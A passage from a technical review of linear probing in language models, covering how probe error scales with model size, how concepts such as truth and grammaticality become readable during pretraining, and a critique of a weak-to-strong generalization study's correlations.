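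The gap of 0.25 arises mostly because the 72B model needs fewer labels. If the 0.5B model had the 72B model's lower floor but still needed as many labels as it does now, its error would be 0.43. If it kept its own floor but needed as few labels as the 72B model, its error would be 0.27. With a million labels, both models are practically at their floors, and the remaining gap of 0.11 is the difference between those floors. Two studies can therefore both report that a concept is more accessible in a larger model while measuring almost unrelated improvements.

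The law is only a rough guide at small numbers of labels. For the 72B model, the learning curve implies a measured error of about 0.13 at 1,000 labels, while the law predicts 0.19. Across all the Qwen2.5 measurements for truth, the law's predictions were typically off by 0.030 and at most by 0.115. The square-root dependence on N is also approximate. When Wu and Wei fitted the exponent of N separately in the other model families, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.64.

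### The single-layer probe

For the ordinary linear probe, Wu and Wei fitted α = 0.28 on the same task and family, so doubling the model's size multiplies the error floor by 0.82. The error falls more gradually as labels accumulate, which takes one more constant, g:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g)

The fit gives B = 304 and g = 0.61 as the constants for linear accessibility. They should not be mixed with the values 0.22 and 3,400.

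The next table shows the halfway point D₀ for both probes and the best single layer in a sweep with 100,000 labels. The last column shows how much higher the error was at the final layer than at the best one.

| Qwen2.5 model | Width | Layers | D₀, all-layer | D₀, single-layer | Best layer | Extra error at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 24 | 8,177 | 1,788 | 67% | 0.084 |
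| 1.5B | 1,536 | 28 | 2,036 | 395 | 64% | 0.085 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 36 | 975 | 127 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 28 | 2,132 | 99 | 68% | 0.049 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 48 | 846 | 65 | 65% | 0.022 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 64 | 1,356 | 63 | 70% | 0.025 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 80 | 243 | 15 | 80% | 0.018 |

The gap between the smallest and largest models would be about 0.07 wider if every model were read at its last layer instead of its best layer. A comparison of sizes should therefore choose a layer separately for each model. In their main experiments, Wu and Wei chose from five relative depths between 40% and 100% for most models, and from eight for Gemma-4.

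Truth was hard to read at the first layer at all seven sizes, with an error between 0.40 and 0.48, so the 72B model's wide activations alone did not make truth readable. This partly makes up for the lack of untrained models as a baseline, although a full set of random layers could still behave differently from one trained layer.

The two probes also differ more in small models. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error was 0.08 lower on the 0.5B model, but on the 32B and 72B models the difference was less than 0.005. Small models may spread information about truth over several layers and tokens, while large models have nearly all of it available at a single layer and token. If so, the improvement with size comes partly from where the information is, and not only from how much of it there is.

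### Other concepts

The trend also holds for concepts other than truth. Probe error fell with model size in all 30 combinations of task and model family that Wu and Wei tested, with both probes, but the rate varied widely. With the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5, doubling the model's size reduced the error by 25% for harmful requests but by 11% for policy violations, where the probe had to judge whether content broke a given rule. For policy violations in Gemma-4, a doubling reduced the error by only about 3%.

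Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, found a similar trend for grammaticality, a very different concept, across 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained mass-mean probes on sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested them on 67 datasets, each covering one kind of grammatical contrast. They counted a dataset as readable if the probe was more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points.

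By this standard, 13.4% of the datasets were readable in the smallest model, Pythia-14M, and 94.0% in Qwen3-14B. These percentages overstate the change, because a small gain in accuracy can move a dataset past the five-point threshold. Even in the five models with the strongest results, successful probes averaged about 67% accuracy on English.

Li and Kim also trained probes on one kind of contrast and tested them on others. Model size explained 51.5% of the variation in success between models at the word where the error became clear, and 59.0% at the final punctuation mark. Much of the variation was due to other differences. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had the best result at the punctuation mark, although several of the other models were larger.

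The probes relied on more than how probable each sentence was. Li and Kim trained some of them on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, reversing the usual relationship between grammaticality and probability. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model, although the number of readable datasets fell more in the smallest models.

One way to test whether a model distinguishes a grammatical sentence from a similar ungrammatical one is to check whether it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. In small models, the probe did worse than this test by up to 13.4 percentage points, so these models had information about grammar that the probe could not read well. In larger models the gap shrank, and in some the probe did better by up to 6.9 points.

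That suggests linear accessibility can grow faster than a model's knowledge of the concept. However, Li and Kim read only the final layer. If reading the final layer lowers accuracy on grammar more for small models than for large ones, as it does for truth in Qwen2.5, reading a better layer would reduce the probe's disadvantage.

### What else changes with size

#### Depth and width

Wu and Wei compared three pairs of models with the same number of layers but different numbers of parameters: Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, and Qwen3.5 4B and 9B. On all six tasks, the single-layer probe had a lower error on the larger model of each pair. The average reduction was about 40%, almost exactly what the size law predicts from the parameter counts. The improvement therefore doesn't require extra layers.

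Width is harder to separate from size, because it grows roughly with √N in the Qwen2.5 family. The label law fits almost equally well when width replaces √N. But Qwen2.5 14B and 32B have the same width, and on five of the six tasks, the all-layer probe needed fewer labels on the 32B model for every error target that both models could reach. For example, reaching an error of 0.10 on jailbreaks took 96,000 labels on the 14B model and 29,000 on the 32B.

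Truth was the exception, since reaching an error of 0.15 took more labels on the 32B model, although reaching 0.10 took fewer. This comparison holds width constant but not depth, because the 32B model has 16 more layers. Together with the equal-depth pairs, it suggests that width or depth alone is unlikely to explain the trend.

#### Parameters and compute

Mixture-of-experts models run only a fraction of their parameters on each token, which helps to separate the effect of total parameters from that of parameters used per token. One Qwen3.5 model has about 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. With a million labels, its single-layer probe error on truth was 0.044. The size law for ordinary Qwen3.5 models gives 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion. The error of a Gemma-4 mixture-of-experts model also fell between its two predictions, and on a logarithmic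 scale both models' errors were closer to the prediction for total parameters. Total parameters therefore seem to matter more than those used per token, although two models are not much evidence.

Total pretraining compute is still a confound. It is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens, so it rises with size even if every model sees the same text. Probe error also falls during the pretraining of a single model, so the size law for finished models may partly reflect extra compute. To separate the effects of size and compute, researchers would have to compare a small model trained for longer with a larger one stopped early, at equal compute, and also compare both at an equal number of tokens.

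#### Family

A size law fitted to one model family can be badly wrong for another. With the all-layer probe for truth, doubling model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 but by 0.93 in Ministral-3. At 8 billion parameters, the fitted laws give an error floor of about 0.06 for Qwen3.5 and 0.11 for OLMo-3. Qwen2.5 needs more than 70 billion parameters to reach 0.06.

Model families can differ in training data, number of training tokens and architecture, so comparing models from different families can change all of these along with size. Comparing sizes within a family removes many of these differences, but it is worth checking that the developer used the same data and training method for every size.

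#### Knowledge

A model cannot represent the truth of a fact that it has not learned. Wu and Wei deliberately included little-known subjects in their truth dataset, so a small model may have high error because it has not learned the facts, rather than because its representation of truth is hard to read. Marks and Tegmark reduced this problem by using simple facts.

One of the other tasks, sycophancy, partly controls for knowledge. In its dataset, an assistant agrees with a true or false claim, and Wu and Wei kept only facts for which the chat version of Qwen2.5-0.5B judged both the true and false versions correctly. Error still fell by about 25% with each doubling of model size. But only 12% of the facts passed this filter, and random answers would pass 25%, so the control is weak because many of the remaining facts may have been lucky guesses. It would be better to ask every model about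 each fact in several ways and compare probes only on facts that all the models reliably get right.

The truth dataset is also limited because all 37 of its sentence templates are affirmative. The size law may therefore describe how readable the match between subject and object becomes, rather than how readable truth becomes. Repeating the measurements with negated statements would distinguish between the two.

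### Transfer and chat training

Even in a large model, a probe can detect one kind of truth almost perfectly and score below chance on another. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, all the probes that Ying and colleagues trained had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out examples of their own type. In one dataset, the model was asked to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie. A probe trained on these examples had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary kinds of truth.

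The labels probably cause much of this reversal. If the probe partly detected whether a statement was literally true, it would learn to classify true statements as lies and would then rank ordinary statements backwards. The probe trained on all the datasets together still found a general truth direction in the 70B model, but a high score on one dataset cannot show whether that direction has become more accessible.

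For transfer from ordinary kinds of truth to sycophantic lies, chat training mattered more than size. These are the AUROCs that Ying and colleagues report for probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth:

| Llama model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Having nearly nine times as many parameters made no difference in the base versions and little difference in the chat versions. The directions for ordinary truth and sycophantic lies were also less similar after chat training. In the Qwen2.5 models, this change appeared only when Ying and colleagues used a much stronger penalty on the probe's weights, so its size depends on how they fitted the probe.

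Chat training can nevertheless make ordinary truth easier to read. Wu and Wei found that, with 100,000 labels, the single-layer probe's error on the chat versions of Qwen2.5 was 0.60 to 0.87 times its error on the base versions. At the rate they fitted for base models, the same reduction would take roughly one to three doublings in size. Comparing a small base model with a large chat model could therefore overstate the effect of size on ordinary truth and hide the loss of transfer to sycophantic lies. Researchers should compare base models with base models, or chat models with chat models, and report transfer at every size.

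## Following a concept through pretraining

Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developers saved partway through pretraining, can show what pretraining itself contributes. Checkpoints from one run have the same size and architecture but differ in how much text the model has trained on. Comparing models of different sizes cannot show this, because larger models have usually had more pretraining compute as well.

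The Pythia models are especially useful here because researchers can vary model size while holding the amount of training text fixed, or do the reverse. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and, according to *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), all trained on the same text in the same order. The OLMo and Amber families also have public checkpoints. Many training runs lower the learning rate towards the end, so a checkpoint from halfway through differs slightly from the final model of a run half as long.

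### Running the same probe at every checkpoint

The procedure extends a layer sweep:

1. Include the model at step zero, when its weights are still random, and space the other checkpoints closely at the start of pretraining.
2. Use the same examples, training and test split, token and probe settings throughout.
3. Fit a new probe at each checkpoint.
4. Either keep one layer throughout or choose a layer at each checkpoint using validation examples.
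5. Plot the scores against the number of training tokens, since a step can cover twice as many tokens in one run as in another.

The checkpoint at step zero is the untrained baseline. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on its 12th layer. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the pretrained weights.

Each checkpoint needs its own probe because further training can move the direction that a probe reads. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured this effect in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, during reinforcement learning on code, which comes after pretraining. The accuracy of a probe fitted at the start fell from 86% to 71%. Probes refitted along the way fell only to 79%, so about half of the first probe's decline happened because it was out of date.

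### An early rise and a long plateau

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, trained linear probes on all 32 layers of 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model. The probes covered five concepts: truthfulness, toxicity, privacy, stereotyping, and whether someone had randomly changed the case of letters in a sentence. Accuracy on all five rose early in pretraining, then fluctuated for the rest of the run. It was highest in the middle layers, around layer 18. Early checkpoints of OLMo 7B also had readable concepts in their middle layers.

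A model may keep changing after accuracy plateaus. Qian and colleagues also estimated the statistical dependence between activations and labels, and found that it generally kept rising. But their estimate relies on distances between activations, so a change in the activations' overall scale could also have affected it.

In the public checkpoints, the researchers' measure of how much each layer retained about the input seemed only to fall, so they reran the beginning of pretraining and saved more checkpoints. These showed an early phase, before the first public checkpoint, in which the measure rose.

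### Single words before combinations

To see the early rise in more detail, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed OLMo-2 1B every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000, or about 76 billion tokens. The study used four sets of paired sentences:

- Standard moral pairs differ in one loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman".
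- Sentiment pairs differ in one adjective, such as "excellent" or "terrible".
- Compositional moral pairs differ in milder words whose moral weight depends on the rest of the sentence. For example, someone lies to her parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" her brother.
- Syntax pairs contrast a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one.

The onset of a concept is the first checkpoint at which probe accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reaches 70%.

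| Pairs | Word-only accuracy | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard moral | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Compositional moral | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Syntax | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The gap of about 4,000 steps between the two kinds of moral item is consistent with models learning the associations of single words before they learn to combine words. But Reblitz-Richardson points out that the order of onset also matches the order of the word-only scores exactly. A dataset whose labels are easier to predict from words alone will cross any fixed threshold sooner. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the onset for compositional items ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000 across four random splits.

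A transfer test gives better evidence that the model combines words. The compositional pairs come in four types, which vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types and tested them on the fourth, which shares almost no contrasting words with the others. Accuracy was 55% at step zero, 67% at step 2,000 and 78% at step 5,000, and levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000. In the finished model it was 85%, compared with 60% for a word-only classifier. Accuracy on this test passed 70% by step 3,000, so the 4,000-step gap depends partly on how one measures onset.

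### Measuring fragility after accuracy levels off

The standard moral probe reached about 95% accuracy by step 4,000 and stayed there. To look for changes that accuracy could no longer register, Reblitz-Richardson measured each probe's fragility, meaning how easily noise in the activations makes it fail. The method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the test activations, without refitting the probe, and raises σ in steps. The critical noise is

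σ* = the smallest σ tested at which accuracy falls below 60%

A low σ* means a fragile probe. Suppose every test example lies on the correct side of the probe's boundary, at a distance of 0.5. Accuracy then falls to 60% when σ is about 2. If the distance is 2, accuracy falls to 60% when σ is about 8. Both probes are perfect without noise, but the second has a margin four times as wide.

Doubling every activation would also double the critical noise, σ*, without making the concept easier to read. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the average critical noise for the standard moral probe fell from 18.3 to 4.7, but most of that drop came from a change in the scale of the activations. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to a standard size before fitting the probe, critical noise rose slightly, from 13.8 to 15.0. Reblitz-Richardson still recommends the unscaled measure for comparing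 one layer across checkpoints, but this result suggests that rescaling is necessary there too.

In a separate experiment, fragility did differ between models with similar probe accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint on fables, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text by Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 74% or 75% in all three. After rescaling, critical noise was 1.37 for the repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two texts. The repeated statements seem to have produced a narrower margin, but the confidence interval for the difference from the fables only just excluded zero.

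### Information given in the prompt

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether probes could read information that appears only in the prompt, unlike truth and sentiment, which depend on what a model learned in pretraining. Each prompt paired six names with six tasks, added some distracting text and ended with a query such as "The task for Ben is:". The probe read a middle layer at the last token and had to identify Ben's task. The pairings were new in every prompt, so the name alone didn't reveal the task. Guessing at random among the prompt's six tasks would be right 17% of the time.

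In the Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, probe accuracy stayed near that level throughout pretraining. In the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, it rose and ended between 0.65 and 0.71. This looks like a threshold between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, with little gain from size above it. In contrast, Wu and Wei found that probe error fell smoothly as models grew.

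The results may not conflict. Wu and Wei's smallest model has 0.5 billion parameters, so their size law is untested in most of the range where the Pythia probes failed. The studies also score probes differently. A probe that has to name the right task gets no credit for moving it from tenth place to second, but its AUROC would rise. Finally, a model can learn facts about the world one at a time, but it probably needs a working mechanism for looking up a pairing before a probe can read any of the answers.

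The lack of clear improvement in smaller models is better supported than the similar levels reached by larger ones. In a second implementation with a different choice of layer, the 410-million-parameter model again showed no clear improvement, but the 1.4-billion-parameter model reached 0.97. The larger models' similar levels of 0.65 to 0.71 may therefore result from always using the middle layer, not from a limit that they all share.

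The OLMo-2 results are inconclusive. Accuracy rose in the 1B and 13B models, ending at 2.3 and 1.6 times the accuracy of random guessing among the tasks in the prompt, respectively. The 7B series has only six checkpoints, stops at 34 billion tokens and shows no clear trend. The release also lacks the code that produced the OLMo probes, so nobody can check how Ravulapalli and Chadha chose the layers or built the prompts.

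### How truth could become linear

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why learning to predict text could make truth readable along a direction. It suggests that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that detects a false statement can predict the next words better by assigning higher probability to further false statements.

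Their direct evidence for this clustering is weak. In about 2,900 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as they would be by chance. But those labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an event labelled false may come from an accurate report that something did not occur.

To study the mechanism, they trained a transformer with one attention layer on sequences of two facts, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". In a share ρ of the sequences, both facts were correct. In the rest, random attributes replaced both answers. Once a model has memorized the facts, knowing which kind of sequence it is in improves its prediction of the last word by up to

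−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

The gain is 1 bit if half the sequences are true, 0.72 bits if 80% are, and 0.08 bits if 99% are. In their simplest model, the layer comes to exploit this as follows:

1. It learns to map each subject to its attribute, so "France" adds a vector for "Paris". This is plain memorization.
2. It also learns to subtract the subject and attribute that actually appeared, and to map the attribute back to the subject it belongs to.
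3. After "France Paris", these contributions cancel. After "France Rome", the layer adds Paris − Rome + Italy − France, and nothing cancels.
4. The vector for a false pair is therefore longer. Normalization divides each vector by its length, which shrinks everything else in the false vector.
5. After a true pair, the model's prediction of the next attribute is sharper. After a false one, it is flatter, as it should be if the next attribute is random.

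The fourth step makes truth linear. Suppose the vector also contains a component for the current word and another for its position, and that these two components and the four leftover parts in a false pair each have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another.

| Pair | Length | Position component before normalization | Position component after |
|---|---|---|---|
| France Paris | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |
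| France Rome | √6 ≈ 2.45 | 1 | 0.41 |

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, in this simple model, no linear probe can separate true from false at the attribute's token without normalization. After normalization, a probe that reads only the position component separates them with a threshold of 0.56.

They then trained all the parameters of a similar model on data in which 99% of the sequences were true. It memorized the facts within the first 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500 batches, and the change was quite abrupt. Around the same time, the model became less confident in its memorized answers after a false statement. When every training sequence was true, this model never developed a readable truth direction. Small transformers trained on natural sentences went through the same two phases.

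#### Evidence from pretrained models

Pretrained models behave partly as this account predicts. In Llama 3 8B, the probability of a correct answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering along the truth direction tended to raise that probability again. However, the drop could also occur because the model detects a pattern of wrong answers in the prompt, which doesn't require a general representation of truth.

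Ravfogel and colleagues also followed Pythia 6.9B through pretraining. They gave it statements preceded by true or false context and trained a probe to tell whether the context was true. The last column shows how much more uncertain the model's prediction was after false context, measured by entropy.

| Step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC | Extra uncertainty after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
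| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

All three measures rise together, with no delay between memorizing facts and separating true from false. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because a real model is continually trained on new facts. They also found no sign that normalization creates the separation in Pythia, where truth becomes readable gradually over many layers. The incentive they describe may well apply to large models, but their specific mechanism probably doesn't.

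### What more pretraining adds

Once a probe can read a concept from single words, more pretraining barely raises its score. Even on the compositional moral items, transfer accuracy rose only from 83% at step 36,000 to 85% in the finished model, which had trained on roughly 30 times as much text.

A direction can also remain useful long after it first appears. Qian and colleagues took a truth direction from a checkpoint halfway through Amber's pretraining and used it to steer AmberChat, the chat version of the finished model. This raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 0.37 to 0.68, compared with 0.66 using a direction from AmberChat itself.

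More pretraining extends a concept to cases the model has not yet learned. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 kinds of fact, such as the largest city in a country, at eight OLMo checkpoints. For each kind, they tested whether one linear map could approximate the model's computation from subject to answer. They used the map to edit the subject's vector and counted how often the model's answer changed as intended.

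The success rate was above 90% for kinds of fact whose subjects and answers had appeared together, on average, at least about 1,000 times for the 7B model and 4,000 times for the 1B model. Whether they appeared together early or late in pretraining did not matter. The evidence is correlational, and frequent facts may be easier in other ways. Still, it suggests that truth probes can keep improving after simpler probes have levelled off because rarer facts keep passing the threshold.

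A model can also become better at using information already in its activations. When a Pythia model named the wrong task, Ravulapalli and Chadha steered its activations towards the correct task, towards the task the probe had picked, or in a random direction. The table shows the share of errors each method corrected.

| Model | Step | Correct task | Probe's choice | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
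| Pythia 1.4B | 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,000 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 8,000 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 143,000 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

In the 1.4B model, steering towards the correct task already worked well by step 8,000, so later gains in steering towards the probe's chosen task probably came mostly from more accurate choices by the probe. In the 6.9B model, steering towards the correct task became much more effective between steps 8,000 and 143,000. This suggests that the model's output became more responsive to information about the task, although the steered layer also changed between checkpoints.

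Even at the end of pretraining, a model could answer a prompt incorrectly although a probe could identify the right task. In the second implementation, the finished 1.4B model answered 61% of the prompts correctly, and the probe identified the right task in 95% of the cases the model got wrong. The 95% figure may depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In a separate test with new wording, a probe on the final layer identified the right task in only 14% of the model's errors, no better than guessing among the six tasks.

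## Testing whether accessibility predicts learning from weak labels

If students learn a concept from weak labels because they can already represent it in an easily readable form, checkpoints with better probe scores should learn better from weak labels. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained students from 471 checkpoints and found that probe scores correlated positively with student performance in both model families. These correlations are weaker evidence for this explanation than they look, mainly because almost everything about a model improves early in pretraining.

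### The checkpoint experiment

The students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and the weak supervisors were models from the same families with about 1 billion parameters. Each example contained a user's message and two responses, and the models had to learn which response was marked as better. One dataset was about helpfulness and the other about harmlessness.

Yao and colleagues divided each dataset into three sets of 4,000 examples. They used the first to train models, including the ceilings, on correct labels. The supervisor labelled the second set for the students, and the third was the test set. They trained the students on the weak labels for only one pass, to limit overfitting. The accuracies are averages over five random seeds.

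In both families and on both tasks, student accuracy was poor at the earliest checkpoints, rose past the supervisor's, and then levelled off and fluctuated. For Pythia, the poor phase lasted about 15 checkpoints, which cover only the first 4,000 of 143,000 pretraining steps. Pythia's developers saved 11 checkpoints in the first 512 steps and one every 1,000 steps after that.

The supervisor's accuracy is the same for every student in a family, so anything that predicts student accuracy predicts the gain over the supervisor equally well. Predicting student accuracy is not enough to predict PGR, because the ceiling also changes between checkpoints. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, a student at 62% with a ceiling of 64% and a later one at 66% with a ceiling of 72% both have a PGR of 50%. A probe that predicts the four-point rise in accuracy may only be predicting how well the checkpoint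 learns the task from any labels.

### Probe scores against evaluation loss

To measure linear accessibility, Yao and colleagues trained probes on the last token's activations at every layer for four-fifths of the examples, then tested them on the rest. They mostly report results for the final layer. They then compared how well probe accuracy and evaluation loss (a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text) predicted student accuracy.

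R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit on the predictor accounts for. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the checkpoints. It is negative for loss because lower loss is better.

| Students and task | R², probe | R², loss | Rank correlation, probe | Rank correlation, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.662 | 0.370 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
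| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.898 | 0.261 | 0.76 | −0.62 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.440 | 0.448 | 0.66 | −0.49 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.560 | 0.349 | 0.39 | −0.47 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that probes are substantially more predictive than loss. This holds for Pythia by both R² and rank correlation. For OLMo, it depends on the measure, with loss narrowly ahead by R² on helpfulness and ahead by rank correlation on harmlessness. Neither difference is large enough to show that loss is better, since a rank correlation of 0.4 from 50 checkpoints has a standard error of more than 0.1 even if the checkpoints are independent.

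R² may also exaggerate probes' advantage over loss. Loss usually falls steeply at first and then slowly, so its relationship with student accuracy could be strong but curved, and a straight line would fit it badly. For Pythia on harmlessness, the gap between probe and loss is much smaller by rank correlation (0.76 against 0.62) than by R² (0.898 against 0.261).

Loss is an easy predictor to beat because it contains no information about the task, while a probe is trained on correct labels for the task the student has to learn. A harder test would compare the probe with another measure that uses the same labels, such as the ceiling's accuracy.

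### Two curves that rise together

The probe correlations use only the first 50 checkpoints, which include most of the rise. Two quantities that both rise and then level off will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

Suppose 15 early checkpoints have an average probe accuracy of 55% and an average student accuracy of 52%, and 35 later ones average 65% and 60%. Within each group, the two accuracies vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, so probe accuracy does not predict which of two early or two late checkpoints makes the better student. Across all 50, R² is still about 0.65 and the rank correlation about 0.63, both close to the real values for Pythia on helpfulness. The published correlations therefore cannot rule out that the real data have this structure, though the example does not show that they do.

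The OLMo results on harmlessness look somewhat like this. The R² of 0.560 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.75, but the rank correlation is only 0.39. A few very poor early checkpoints could produce this gap, because they affect a fitted line much more than a ranking. For Pythia, 11 of the 50 checkpoints come from the first 512 steps, when the model has barely trained.

Many other measures would show the same pattern. For example, Ravfogel and colleagues found that the share of facts Pythia 6.9B completed correctly rose steeply early on. That share would probably correlate with student accuracy too, whether or not knowing those facts helps a model judge harmlessness.

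The p-values, which range from about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻²⁵, don't address this problem. They match what the formula gives for 50 independent observations, but neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model. Suppose each measure has a correlation of 0.9 between one checkpoint and the next. A standard correction for the effective number of observations is

n(1 − r₁r₂) / (1 + r₁r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are those two correlations. It reduces 50 checkpoints to about five. With five independent observations, an R² of 0.66 has a p-value of about 0.09.

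The checkpoints after the first 50 would make a better test, because both curves have flattened by then. Pythia has 104 of these checkpoints and OLMo has 267, and Yao and colleagues have already trained students from them. A correlation there would be hard to attribute to both curves rising together. Finding no correlation would be less informative, since much of the remaining variation may be noise. With 4,000 test examples, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

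### Frozen or fine-tuned students

Yao and colleagues do not make clear how much of each student they trained. In one place they report accuracy from "a linear projection head attached to the frozen backbone", which means the pretrained weights stayed fixed and only a final linear layer changed. But elsewhere they repeatedly describe the students as fine-tuned.

If the backbone was frozen, each student is itself a linear probe. It reads the same final layer as the probe that measures accessibility, and differs mainly in learning from weak labels instead of correct ones. A strong correlation would then be almost guaranteed. If the supervisor's mistakes were random, for instance, both probes would approach the same direction given enough examples. The result would still show that weak labels are good enough to find a readable direction, but not that accessibility predicts what happens when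 all the weights can change.

The training settings suggest that Yao and colleagues used full fine-tuning. One pass through 4,000 examples in batches of 16 takes 250 steps. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and the common Adam optimizer, each weight can move by roughly 0.0025 in total, while the random starting weights of a linear layer with 4,096 inputs are typically around 0.01. Such a layer would stay fairly close to its random start, although many small changes can add up. Burns and colleagues trained linear layers on frozen models with a learning rate of 10⁻³ and 200 passes through the data. Yao and colleagues also mention months of computation, which would be surprising if they had trained only linear layers.

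It is also unclear which models were probed. The text says the probes were run on the pretrained checkpoints, but two plot captions refer to the probe accuracy of "each weak-to-strong model". If the probes were run on fully fine-tuned students, probe accuracy would already reflect the weak-label training, so it could not be used to predict the result of that training.

Even a frozen-backbone result would have some value, because Burns and colleagues found qualitatively similar trends in frozen and fully fine-tuned students, though fine-tuning gave better results. But the same checkpoints may not do well under both methods, even if the average trends are similar.

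### A starting direction from pretraining

Yao and colleagues also offer a theory of why pretraining matters. It represents each model as a direction (a unit vector). The target direction is v*, and the correct label for an input x is f(v*·x) for some nonlinear function f. The dot product of the supervisor's direction with v* is γ, so the supervisor is perfect when γ is 1 and uninformative when γ is 0.

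Inputs vary more along one direction, v, than along any other. Pretraining finds this direction without using labels, and the student starts there. Its alignment with the target is

ρ = |v·v*|

A student without pretraining starts in a random direction, which is almost perpendicular to the target when there are thousands of dimensions. If the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, such a student makes practically no progress even on correct labels, for the kind of function f that the theory assumes.

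A pretrained student can do better if it starts within some region around the target. There, training on weak labels pulls it towards the target with a strength of at least

μd² − φd

where d is its distance from the target, μ measures how steeply the error rises around the target, and φ limits how far the supervisor's mistakes can distort the pull. The expression is positive only while d is greater than φ/μ. The student therefore improves at first and then stalls at a distance that depends on the supervisor, much like the rise and plateau during training.

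#### The advantage at the start

The distance between two unit vectors is √(2 − 2c), where c is their dot product. In the ideal case where pretraining finds v exactly, the student therefore starts at a distance of √(2 − 2ρ) from the target, and the supervisor is at √(2 − 2γ). In the main simulations, γ is 0.5, so the supervisor's distance is 1, and any student with ρ above 0.5 starts closer to the target than its supervisor. The student has not yet trained on the weak labels at this point, but they have been used to choose whether it starts from v or −v.

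It is possible to work out how much the weak labels can add. They depend only on the supervisor's direction, so on average, training moves the student only within the plane that contains v and the supervisor's direction. If the errors in these two directions are unrelated, the best alignment available in that plane is

√[(ρ² + γ² − 2ρ²γ²) / (1 − ρ²γ²)]

The table applies this formula to a supervisor with γ = 0.5.

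| ρ | Student's starting distance | Supervisor's distance | Closest the student can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

At ρ = 0.7, the student can end up at most 0.29 closer to the target than its supervisor, and it has about three-quarters of that lead at the start. At ρ = 0.9, it starts with nearly all of its maximum lead. In one simulation, Yao and colleagues describe students with starting alignments of 0.7 or more as breaking through the supervisor's level, but these students were already above that level when they started.

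Weak labels matter more when the student starts out worse than its supervisor. In another simulation, a student with ρ = 0.4 began further from the target than its supervisor and still overtook it at a suitable learning rate. Under the formula, this can happen because the student and the supervisor make different errors, and a direction between theirs partly cancels both. With long enough training, the student drifts towards the supervisor's direction, which fits the weak labels perfectly.

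#### How far the theory reaches

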